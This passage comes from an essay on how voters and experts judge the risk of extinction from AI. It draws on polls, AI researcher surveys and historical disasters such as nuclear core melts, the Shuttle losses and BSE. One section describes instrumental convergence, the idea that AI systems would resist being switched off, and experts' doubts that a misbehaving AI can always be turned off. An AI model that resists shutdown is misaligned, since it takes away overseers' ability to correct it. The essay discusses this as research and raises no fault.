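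The shortcut fails when people treat whatever a distrusted person says as false. Someone who dismisses executives' reassurances because they profit from AI, and their warnings because they are executives, will learn nothing from either. Voters also need someone they trust. Quinnipiac found that 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, which is a consistent position for people who don't believe the companies and can't check for themselves. The conservatives in the focus groups similarly rejected the executives' warnings but accepted the account of an actual incident, although they had only the researchers' word for it.

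### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about extinction from AI. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about it then. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%.

Both groups had lived through the same three years of AI progress. If people were judging the evidence for themselves, conservatives should have moved in the same direction as liberals, even if not as far, but they didn't move. Many people on both sides were probably taking cues from politicians and commentators they agree with, and President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk. Cultural cognition may also have played a part, since the two sides hold different values.

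A less damning explanation is that liberals and conservatives trust different sources. The executives' warnings persuaded the liberals in the focus groups more than the conservatives, and each group may have responded reasonably given whom it trusted. Liberals may also think AI is more dangerous with Trump in charge of regulating it, which isn't foolish to consider. On either explanation, many votes would depend on the judgment of a few trusted sources, and if those sources were wrong, their followers would all make the same mistake.

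Some polls show a smaller divide. In Politico's poll, 70% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, and the two groups were equally likely to call it almost certain. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking found no significant effect of politics on overall concern about AI, but its study had only about 400 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect.

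The strongest evidence that people take political cues about AI comes from a question about trust rather than extinction. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, after a Republican had replaced a Democrat as president, the figures were 44% and 56%. Overall confidence stayed at about 46%. New evidence about AI can't easily explain the reversal between the parties.

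Democrats and Republicans had not swapped positions on regulation. In the same survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. Party loyalty may therefore affect a vote on regulation less than it affects opinions of how dangerous AI is, at least until the parties take clearly opposing positions on regulation too.

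## Studies of bias and disagreement among experts

Slovic wrote in 1987 that experts seem prone to many of the same biases as the public, particularly when they have to go beyond the available data and rely on intuition. AI researchers have to do this when they estimate the risk of extinction from AI, because nobody has data on such an event. Voters who follow the experts because they can't judge AI's dangers for themselves may therefore be relying on biased estimates.

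### Confidence without data

In 1976 the engineers Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known specialists in soil and foundations to predict how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way. Each specialist also gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the ranges had been as good as the specialists thought, and their errors had been unrelated, this would have happened less than 1% of the time:

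0.5⁷ ≈ 0.008

The experts' errors were probably related, since people who learn the same methods tend to make the same mistakes. That makes the result less surprising, but it also makes agreement among experts weaker evidence than it seems.

Some experts are much better than others at judging how much they know. When weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. They forecast every day and find out the next day whether they were right, whereas someone who estimates the chance of an AI takeover never gets such feedback.

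Short-term forecasts about AI, like weather forecasts, can soon be checked against what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a group made up largely of junior AI professionals, whose median predictions were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. Three-quarters of the same group saw more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their accuracy on the 2025 tests is a reason to trust their forecasts for the next year's tests, but it is only weak evidence that their estimates of catastrophic risk are accurate.

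### Toxicologists and their employers

Toxicologists have plenty of data, but much of it comes from animals, and they have to judge what it means for people. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic's *Intuitive Toxicology*, a short version of their 1992 article, compared 170 members of the US Society of Toxicology with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. *Intuitive Toxicology II*, by Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues, repeated much of the survey with 150 Canadian toxicologists and compared them with 1,506 members of the Canadian public.

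A basic principle of toxicology is that the dose makes the poison, so a chemical that is deadly in large amounts may be harmless in tiny ones. Many lay respondents instead saw chemicals as either safe or dangerous, a view that 94% of the Canadian toxicologists rejected. Fewer than half of the Portland residents, and fewer than a quarter of a national sample, recognized that exposure to a cancer-causing chemical doesn't make a person likely to get cancer. People with this all-or-nothing view of chemicals also tended to want chemical risks reduced at any cost.

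The toxicologists were far less united about animal tests, on which their field depends. The table shows how many Canadians agreed with two statements.

| Group | An animal's reaction to a chemical reliably predicts a human's | If a chemical causes cancer in animals, we can be reasonably sure it will in humans |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 60% | 82% |
| University toxicologists | 72% | 58% |
| Government toxicologists | 68% | 56% |
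| Industry toxicologists | 68% | 42% |

The public trusted animal tests more when the result was alarming, and toxicologists trusted them less. Industry toxicologists trusted the tests about as much as other toxicologists did, except when a test suggested that a chemical was harmful. That gap had been larger in the American survey, where 22% of industry toxicologists agreed with the second statement, compared with 49% of those in universities and 53% of those in government.

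Industry toxicologists in the Canadian survey may have been protecting their employers, but their experience could also explain their answers. Slovic and colleagues warn that the groups differed in experience. Those in industry had worked more with human subjects and product testing, which may have given them sound reasons to doubt that results in rats carry over to people. Each group also had only 37 to 60 people, and the survey can't show which group was right.

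A more technical exercise produced even less agreement. The researchers gave the Canadian toxicologists a summary of four real animal studies of an unnamed industrial chemical and asked how strong the evidence of cancer was in each. Only eight people, about 6%, matched the judgments of the official US panel on all four. Toxicologists who saw stronger evidence of cancer were more likely to be women and to consider nuclear power a high risk to society. Those two characteristics and two others accounted for about 16% of the variation in the judgments. Views on nuclear power have no bearing on whether a chemical causes tumors in mice, so general attitudes to risk seem to have affected how the toxicologists read the results, though most of their disagreement had other causes.

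The toxicologists seem to have recognized the problem, since slightly more than half disagreed that experts can accurately estimate the health risks from chemicals in the environment.

### How wording changes AI researchers' estimates

AI researchers have no equivalent of animal tests for assessing extinction risk, and their answers depend on how the question is asked. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published at six leading conferences and journals. Nearly all of them answered the first question below, and each was then randomly assigned one of the other three.

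| What the researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The chance of "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, if AI outperforms humans at every task | 5% | 9% |
| The chance that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power | 5% | 16% |
| The chance that this happens because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19% |
| The chance that AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14% |

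Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so the third answer should be no higher than the second, but its median was twice as high. The means differ by less, but the difference is still unlikely to be due to chance, and the same pattern appeared in the 2022 survey. Mentioning loss of control may have reminded researchers of a specific way things could go wrong. Americans made a similar mistake when more of them worried about AI ending the human race than about "a technology" doing so.

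The mean answer to the first question, about extremely bad outcomes, is also odd because it is the lowest of the four. Extinction is an extremely bad outcome, so the chance of extremely bad outcomes should be at least as high as the chance of extinction. The question required researchers to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from very good to very bad, which may have led them to give each one a modest share.

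Wording had an even larger effect on dates. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. For every *occupation*, the date was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks. The estimates for tasks also depended on the format of the question. Researchers who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years.

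These researchers work with probabilities professionally, so poor numeracy can't fully explain such effects among the public. Grace and colleagues treat the inconsistencies as evidence that the forecasts are unreliable. The inconsistencies are still much smaller than the 600,000-fold gap between college graduates' two estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, though researchers haven't taken that test.

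Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and worried researchers may also have been more likely to do so. In *FAQ*, a defense of the survey's methods, Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median was still 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is a good answer, because such people had no cause to promote. But it also means that many of these experts had barely considered the question, so their 5% may not reflect much expertise.

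### What AI researchers worry about most

Grace ran her survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. The most recently published large survey is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), although its 4,260 participants answered in the summer of 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues asked participants what one thing about AI worried them most, rather than asking for probabilities.

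Only 3% of the researchers named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%) and misinformation (9%). The 3% excludes related answers, such as failure to control AI (4%) or the development of superintelligent systems (2%). A generous count that also includes vague worries about safety and human disempowerment reaches at most about 12%.

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as evidence that extinction gets too much attention, but it is compatible with Grace's 5%. A researcher can think there is a 1-in-20 chance of catastrophe and still worry most about misinformation, which is already doing harm. Many American voters answered similarly in 2026, calling extinction from AI likely without putting AI among their top political issues. If those answers show that voters neglect the scale of a disaster, then many AI researchers neglect it too.

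Researchers and the British public disagreed more about AI's benefits than about its harms. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 87% of researchers thought the benefits at least balanced the risks, compared with 57% in a 2023 survey of the British public. But when both groups picked harms from a list, they chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

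Researchers may be better than the public at judging AI's risks and benefits separately. In a 2025 study summarized by O'Donovan and colleagues, Luye Bao and two colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists and grouped them and members of the public by their views of AI.

| View of AI | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 41% | 21% |
| Ambiguous | 29% | 46% |
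| Positive | 21% | 4% |
| Skeptical | 10% | 25% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3% |

The scientists were much more positive than the public, but they were also about twice as likely to see both high risks and high benefits. This fits the German survey, in which ratings of risk and usefulness were less closely connected among experts than among the public. Judging risks and benefits separately makes it easier to weigh one against the other, so the scientists seem to have an advantage here.

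### Experts who don't know the arguments

Building AI systems and judging whether they could cause a catastrophe require different knowledge. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly university researchers, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (the paper's summary gives 78%). But 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a danger can be exaggerated and still deserve attention.

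Field also tested whether the experts knew some basic ideas in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as avoiding being switched off, because these help with almost any goal. The paper's summary states that only 21% had heard of it, but the detailed results show that 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it.

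Experts who were less familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be less worried. Of those who knew little about scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 41% thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject well. Someone who has never considered why a system might resist being switched off may be dismissing the danger too quickly.

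Field suggests that skepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the evidence for this is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of only −0.23 with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks, which means it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that view. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried. Field had the experts read one of four randomly assigned passages, three of them warnings about powerful technology, and found no clear change in their views. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but it might have had some effect if missing information were the main obstacle.

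About one in ten of the people Field contacted took part. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship program that funded the study, and they knew slightly less than the other participants about ordinary machine learning. A voter who wants to follow an expert therefore has to choose between people who know more about how current systems work and people who know more about the arguments for catastrophe.

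### Who becomes an AI expert

People choose careers partly based on what they already believe. Suppose that among 100 equally well-informed students considering careers in AI, half think the chance of catastrophe is 2% and half think it is 20%. If five of the first group and 30 of the second go into safety research, the average estimate will be about 17% among safety researchers and 8% among everyone else. The safety researchers will seem to have learned something alarming from their work, even though the difference comes entirely from who chose the field.

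Self-selection can make the views of AI developers look reassuring, because people who think a technology is likely to kill everyone will often decide not to build it. It may also partly explain the high extinction estimates in the 2022 tournament, where many of the experts came from effective altruism.

Money and loyalty can add to the effect after people start work. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than those elsewhere to agree that the public worries too much about AI. But this difference doesn't seem to extend to worry about extinction. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam categorizes the survey's written answers and reports that the share most worried about existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities.

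Some of the highest estimates come from people who have worked at leading AI companies. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. If employees simply said whatever helped their company's sales, we would not expect these figures. The estimates are also far from typical, so a voter who hears mainly from such people will get a misleading idea of what most AI researchers think.

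The people who survey experts have also faced questions about their own interests. In their 2026 paper, O'Donovan and colleagues object that an organization focused on existential risk ran Grace's survey, and that asking for the probability of extinction hides how uncertain researchers are. Grace had already argued that money for such work was easy to find, so she had little reason to please funders. Much of the money went to paying participants, which makes a sample less dependent on people who care about the topic. She also criticizes the response rate of O'Donovan's survey, which she puts at 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The answers they analyzed came from about 4% of the people they invited.

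Both criticisms have some merit. Grace's question draws attention to extinction by asking about it, while O'Donovan's allows only one worry, so respondents can easily leave extinction out. Neither survey is good evidence of what a researcher would recommend after studying the risk carefully.

### Forecasts that keep moving

AI researchers have also had to revise their forecasts sharply. In the 2016 survey, they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The researchers also expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but it took less than three.

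AI progress outpaced expert forecasts even faster in 2026. In April, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete by the end of the year. At the time, AI could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours. Within three weeks, AI had made more than 80% of the progress that the median expert expected by December.

Experts should revise their estimates when they see new evidence, but repeated revisions in the same direction suggest that they revise too little each time. If forecasters can predict that next year's estimate will give an earlier date than this year's, they should already have moved this year's estimate earlier.

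In 2023, researchers expected AI to overtake humans 13 years sooner than they had in 2022, but their median answers to the two extinction questions asked in both years stayed at 5% and 10%. They may have thought that speed makes little difference to the danger, although the experts on the institute's 2026 panel thought a catastrophe was five times as likely if progress was rapid as if it was slow. Or many researchers in 2023 may have given a date and a probability without considering how one affected the other.

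### When to defer to experts

Experts who share some of the public's biases can still know far more. The toxicologists disagreed about animal tests and read the same tables differently, but they were right that a trace of a carcinogen in tap water is very different from a large dose. A voter would have done better to follow them than trust her own intuition about chemicals. AI researchers also know more than the public about how developers train a system, what it can already do, and whether a proposed safeguard has worked in tests. A voter whose fear depends on a mistake about one of these things should accept their correction.

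Experts' knowledge of current AI systems leaves much about the risk of extinction uncertain. They disagree about what future systems will be like, and neither seniority nor a good record on short-term forecasts has been shown to identify who is right. Averaging their answers won't remove an error they share, and the result depends on the type of average used. The same group of answers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16%.

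Between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers in Grace's survey, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Grace notes that people have often claimed nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the surveys give voters a good reason to reject that reassurance. The researchers' estimates may be too high, but a politician can't honestly tell voters that the people who understand AI have ruled the danger out.

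Deferring to experts on the facts does not settle what risk to accept. The Canadian toxicologists were also divided on that question. A third thought society may impose a very small risk on people without their consent, and 55% disagreed.

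## Historical cases of rare technological disasters

In the 1970s, nobody could check whether engineers or the public judged the dangers of nuclear power more accurately, because large reactors had not been running for long. Those reactors now have a record of several decades, and events have also tested some other expert assurances and public fears.

### Core melts

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was a three-year effort to calculate the danger from American reactors. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led it. His team had no major accidents to count, so they traced thousands of ways equipment and operators might fail and combined the probabilities. They mainly looked for ways the fuel could overheat and melt, called a core melt, because only that could release a large amount of radioactivity.

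Rasmussen's team expected one core melt in every 20,000 years of reactor operation, or a 1 in 200 chance each year with 100 reactors running. Most melts would probably kill nobody. The worst accident in the study would kill 3,300 people fairly quickly. *Rating the Risks* puts the chance of such an accident, in a year with 100 reactors, at about 1 in 2 million, but Rasmussen's own table has 1 in 10 million.

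Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, compared such calculations with what happened. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years, with four core-melt accidents: at Dumfries in Scotland (1967), Three Mile Island (1979), Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). Three reactor cores melted at Fukushima, but Rose and Sweeting count them as one accident because the same earthquake and tsunami struck all three reactors. The book chapter *General Conclusions* uses a broader count of 11 core melts.

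| Source of the figure | Core melts | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen's calculation | none counted | 1 in 20,000 |
| Record, with Fukushima as one accident | 4 in 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Record, with Fukushima as three | 6 in 14,766 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Broader count in *General Conclusions* | 11 in 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |

If Rasmussen's rate had applied everywhere, the expected number of accidents worldwide by 2011 would have been about 0.7, and the chance of four or more would have been under 1%. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, likewise concludes that the record rules out the industry's calculated frequencies with very high confidence.

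Part of the gap comes from applying the calculation to reactors it did not cover. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled designs, and the reactors at Chernobyl and Dumfries were of other types. American reactors had one core melt in 3,731 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of at least one in that time was about 17%, so the American record doesn't refute the estimate. But Fukushima's reactors were of a type the team did study.

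The engineers were also too sure of their numbers. The Lewis Committee, which reviewed the study, complained that it had "greatly understated" its margins of error. The paper *WASH-1400* (1981), named after the study's report number, compared the prediction with operating experience and concluded that the core-melt probability "cannot be an underestimation". Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) at the US regulator acknowledged after Fukushima that accident data raised natural questions about whether such calculations were needed and useful.

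Nuclear reactors may have become safer. Rose and Sweeting found that a reactor's yearly chance of having an incident of any kind fell from about 1% in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010. Core melts are too rare to tell whether they have also become less frequent.

### The deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima

Chernobyl killed about 30 workers and firefighters within months. In 2005, United Nations agencies estimated that radiation would eventually kill up to 4,000 of the roughly 600,000 most exposed people. Most estimates for all of Europe fall between about 10,000 and 60,000 deaths. Nobody can count these deaths directly, because a cancer caused by radiation looks like any other cancer.

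Radiation from the Fukushima nuclear accident killed nobody immediately, though Japan's government has attributed one worker's later death from lung cancer to it. Officials link more than 2,000 other deaths in Fukushima Prefecture to the aftermath of the disaster, including those of many elderly people who died during or after the evacuation. Staying might also have killed some people, so the evacuation wasn't necessarily a mistake.

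Over a quarter of the lay people in the 1979 survey expected 100,000 or more deaths in a disastrous year for nuclear power, and many of its opponents expected far more. Most estimates of the deaths from Chernobyl are well below 100,000. A worse accident is possible, but these people probably overestimated the deaths.

Those who expected somewhat more than 10,000 deaths look less mistaken. *Rating the Risks* compared their answers with the study's estimate of 3,300 deaths, which excludes later cancers. Rasmussen's team expected the same accident to cause another 1,500 cancer deaths a year, roughly from the 10th to the 40th year afterward. That adds about 45,000 deaths, so anyone thinking of cancer could have named a number above 10,000 and agreed with Rasmussen's team.

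### Two Shuttles in 135 flights

The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' estimate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

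The program ended in 2011 after 135 flights. NASA had lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003.

| Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.00135 | about 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | about 39% |

The engineers' estimates were clearly closer, but they had the advantage of hindsight, because Feynman collected them after *Challenger* had exploded. There is better evidence that some engineers foresaw the danger. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) retells the story of Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, which supplied the seals on the booster rockets. Six months before the accident, Boisjoly warned managers in a memo that the seals could fail and kill people. The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, he and four colleagues argued for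 a delay. Thiokol's managers agreed at first but overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected.

A member of the public who deferred to experts would have been badly misled by NASA's official figure, but about right if they had trusted the engineers instead. The case also fits Sjöberg's observation that experts tend to see less danger in the risks they manage, although the managers were also under pressure to launch.

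### The roads after September 2001

Public fear can also kill people. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, Gigerenzer (2006) argues that this happened after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when many Americans stopped flying and some drove instead. He cites figures showing that driving 12 miles carries about the same risk of death as a nonstop flight from Boston to Los Angeles. A 500-mile drive is therefore about 42 times as dangerous as the flight, and anyone who drove that far for safety would have had to believe that flying had become more than 40 times as dangerous as before.

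After the September 11 attacks, air travel fell by 20% in October 2001 compared with a year earlier, and by 12% in December. Driving on rural interstate highways, where people make many of their long trips, rose by 5.2% in the last three months of the year. Over the 12 months from October 2001, Gigerenzer counted 1,505 more fatal crashes than expected from the average of earlier years. At 1.06 deaths per fatal crash, that is about 1,595 extra deaths, roughly six times the 256 people who died on the four hijacked planes.

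Other researchers doubted that the September 11 attacks had increased driving. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019), in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents*, describe a 2009 study by Su and colleagues, who pointed out that the rise in total driving in late 2001 almost exactly matched the normal annual increase of about 2.9%. Su and colleagues found a significant increase in road deaths only in the Northeast, near the main attacks, without a matching increase in driving. Citations for driving under the influence of alcohol or drugs also rose there, and they concluded that stress had made people drive worse.

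Gigerenzer and a colleague replied with a state-by-state analysis. In late 2001, monthly driving per person rose by an average of 27 miles across the states, compared with a rise of about 10 miles in earlier years. Driving rose most in states where people had more highways and cars, and traffic deaths rose most in the states with the largest increases in driving.

*Driving fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) estimated 327 extra road deaths a month in late 2001, after accounting for weather, road conditions and trends over time. That is 981 over three months, compared with Gigerenzer's first estimate of 353 for the same period. Blalock and colleagues thought the total could be as high as 2,300. Some effect seems likely, but its estimated size depends heavily on how many road deaths researchers think would have happened anyway. Some travelers may also have driven because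 new security checks made flying slower, rather than out of fear.

The harm from avoiding a danger depends on what people do instead, and the same kind of fear did less harm in Spain and Britain. After bombs killed about 200 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for two months, but driving and road deaths also fell. After the 2005 bombings in London, Ayton and colleagues found that Underground journeys were 7.1% lower than expected and cycling was 10.6% higher. They estimate that 214 more cyclists than expected were killed or injured in the second half of the year, but car casualties did not rise.

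### British beef

British officials tried hard to prevent public alarm about BSE (mad cow disease), a fatal brain disease that vets identified in cattle in 1986. An expert committee led by the zoologist Richard Southwood reported in 1989 that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong.

Ministers repeated the reassurance much more often than the warning. In May 1990, when some schools had taken beef off their menus, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his young daughter a beef burger in front of television cameras. The government's chief medical officer said everyone could eat beef safely. In March 1996, the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, most likely because of exposure to BSE. The new form has since killed 178 people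 in Britain.

The British public inquiry into BSE, or mad cow disease, concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied about the risk to humans. Officials had believed the risk was remote, and they told people too little about the uncertainty because they feared an irrational reaction. Many people felt betrayed when they learned that the disease had probably spread to humans. Officials' low opinion of public judgment had led them to withhold information that people needed to assess the risk.

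The parents who stopped buying beef in 1990 didn't need to estimate the risk accurately. They could easily buy chicken instead, so even a small chance of a fatal disease was reason enough to switch. Americans who drove instead of flying, however, took on a larger danger.

In 2000, epidemiologists calculated that there could eventually be anywhere from 63 to 136,000 cases. The total so far is close to the bottom of that range.

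### When the argument itself may be wrong

Southwood's warning and Holdren's doubts about reactor safety analyses share an idea that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, later turned into a general argument. When experts calculate the probability of a disaster, they are really giving its probability if their reasoning is sound. The reasoning may contain a mistake, and the full probability has to include that possibility:

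P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does:

(1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The result is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. If the catastrophe would kill 6.5 billion people, roughly the world's population when Ord and colleagues were writing, the expected number of deaths rises from 6.5 to about 6,500.

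The chance that a scientific paper contains a serious flaw is probably at least 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Experts can also make serious mistakes when the stakes are obvious. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

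The main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Colliders smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Some people worried that a collision might create a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would turn the whole planet into strange matter. Physicists replied that natural particles from space have been hitting the Moon and stars at higher energies for billions of years without destroying them.

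In one version of this argument, physicists calculated that the risk of a strange-matter disaster from a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, in New York State, was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which is 1.5 million times the calculated limit.

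The safety case did have a flaw. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that our survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction. But when they corrected for this, their estimate of the risk was even lower, below one in a trillion per year.

That correction shows that a safety argument can be wrong even when the disaster is physically impossible, so finding a flaw doesn't make disaster likely. The weak point in the calculation is the reader's 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if the report is flawed, which is a guess. If the reader guessed 1 in a billion instead, the final answer would be about 1 in a billion, the same as the report's figure. Ord and colleagues admit that the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is the hardest part to estimate.

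They think experts can reduce the problem by offering independent arguments, as physicists did for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that any black holes would decay at once. Any that didn't would carry an electric charge, which would make cosmic rays a good test of their danger. Even if both arguments failed, the survival of dense stars implied that a black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet's natural lifetime. The conclusion that the collider was safe could be wrong only if all three arguments failed.

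*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke of disaster probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to support a probability that low, even when the physics is good.

Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning would not prohibit everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to do so. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the 10% chance that one in a million is right raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

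None of this supports the highest lay estimates. A person's estimate of a 5% chance that a collider will destroy the world is still far above one in a million. The argument also matters less when the experts' estimate is high. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the superforecasters' reasoning about AI is flawed, and a 5% chance of extinction if it is. Their 0.38% estimate becomes about 0.84%, which is roughly double but not 1,000 times as high. The argument is most useful against someone who says an AI catastrophe is practically impossible.

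Price concludes from such cases that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. He compares this with an emergency room, where doctors accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. The rule is sensible for deciding what to investigate, but the road deaths after September 2001 show that acting on a fear can also kill people.

### How much a few cases can prove

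We may overestimate how predictable these cases were because we know how they ended, a tendency Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. A forecast can also be reasonable even if the unlikely outcome occurs. If Southwood's committee had given BSE a 5% chance of infecting people, the later deaths would not prove that estimate wrong. Critics have a stronger case against the officials who left out the uncertainty, because the committee had already published its warning.

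The cases in this section are also a biased sample, because people remember *Challenger*, where the engineers were right, and forget most warnings that came to nothing. If engineers had objected to 20 earlier launches that went well, Boisjoly's warning would look less impressive and the managers' decision more understandable. A fair test would take every warning and reassurance from some period, instead of a few famous cases, and check how often each type of statement was right.

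Some fears are never tested. Lathrop (1981), in *Evaluating Technological Risk*, describes a plan for a natural gas terminal at Oxnard, California. A technical analysis found the site very safe, but it also described an extremely unlikely accident that could kill up to 70,000 people. The political process then led to a rule that the terminal must be away from any city, which excluded Oxnard. The absence of a disaster there can't show whether the rule prevented one or wasted money.

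A single accident can refute an extreme claim about risk but can't establish the true risk. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle program's 25th flight. If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 per flight had been right, the chance of any loss in 25 flights would have been only about 1 in 4,000, so the accident was strong evidence against it. But the accident did little to distinguish a risk of 1 in 50 per flight, which gives a 40% chance of at least one loss in 25 flights, from a risk of 1 in 200, which gives 12%.

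A clean record proves even less about a small risk. To be 95% confident that core melts happen less than once in 20,000 reactor-years, engineers would need about 60,000 reactor-years without one:

0.05 ≈ (1 − 1/20,000)^60,000

The world's 443 reactors would take about 135 years to accumulate 60,000 reactor-years of operation. The Large Hadron Collider's running without catastrophe is similarly poor evidence against a one-in-a-million risk, since people who believed that figure also expected no catastrophe.

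Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether an analysis correctly predicts smaller, more common failures. Reactor disasters are too rare to test Rasmussen's odds for the worst one, but core melts happen often enough to cast doubt on an earlier step in his calculation. AI developers could similarly predict how often a system's safeguards will fail in ordinary use, and then publish how often they do.

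## The argument that dread and consent are values, not errors

A voter who knows the odds and the death toll still has to decide whether to accept the danger. Defenders of lay judgment argue that much of what critics call error is this kind of decision. They add that experts make value judgments too, including when they choose how to measure risk.

### Choosing a measure

In *The Risk Game*, Slovic argues that dangers are real but that people invented the concept of risk to help them cope with danger, so no single measure of risk is correct. Assessors can count deaths per million people, per factory or per ton of product, or the years of life lost. Slovic rejects the usual approach, in which assessors define risk as the chance of injury, damage or loss and try to measure it objectively.

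The choice of risk measure can reverse a conclusion. Between 1950 and 1970, coal mines became much safer as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous as measured by deaths per worker, because each worker was producing more coal. A government that needs a certain amount of coal may care more about the first figure, and a union leader about the second.

Even a plain count of deaths involves a value judgment, because it gives the same weight to the death of a child and the death of a 90-year-old. Counting years of life lost would give the child more weight. Slovic argues that treating all deaths as equal is also a choice that someone has to defend.

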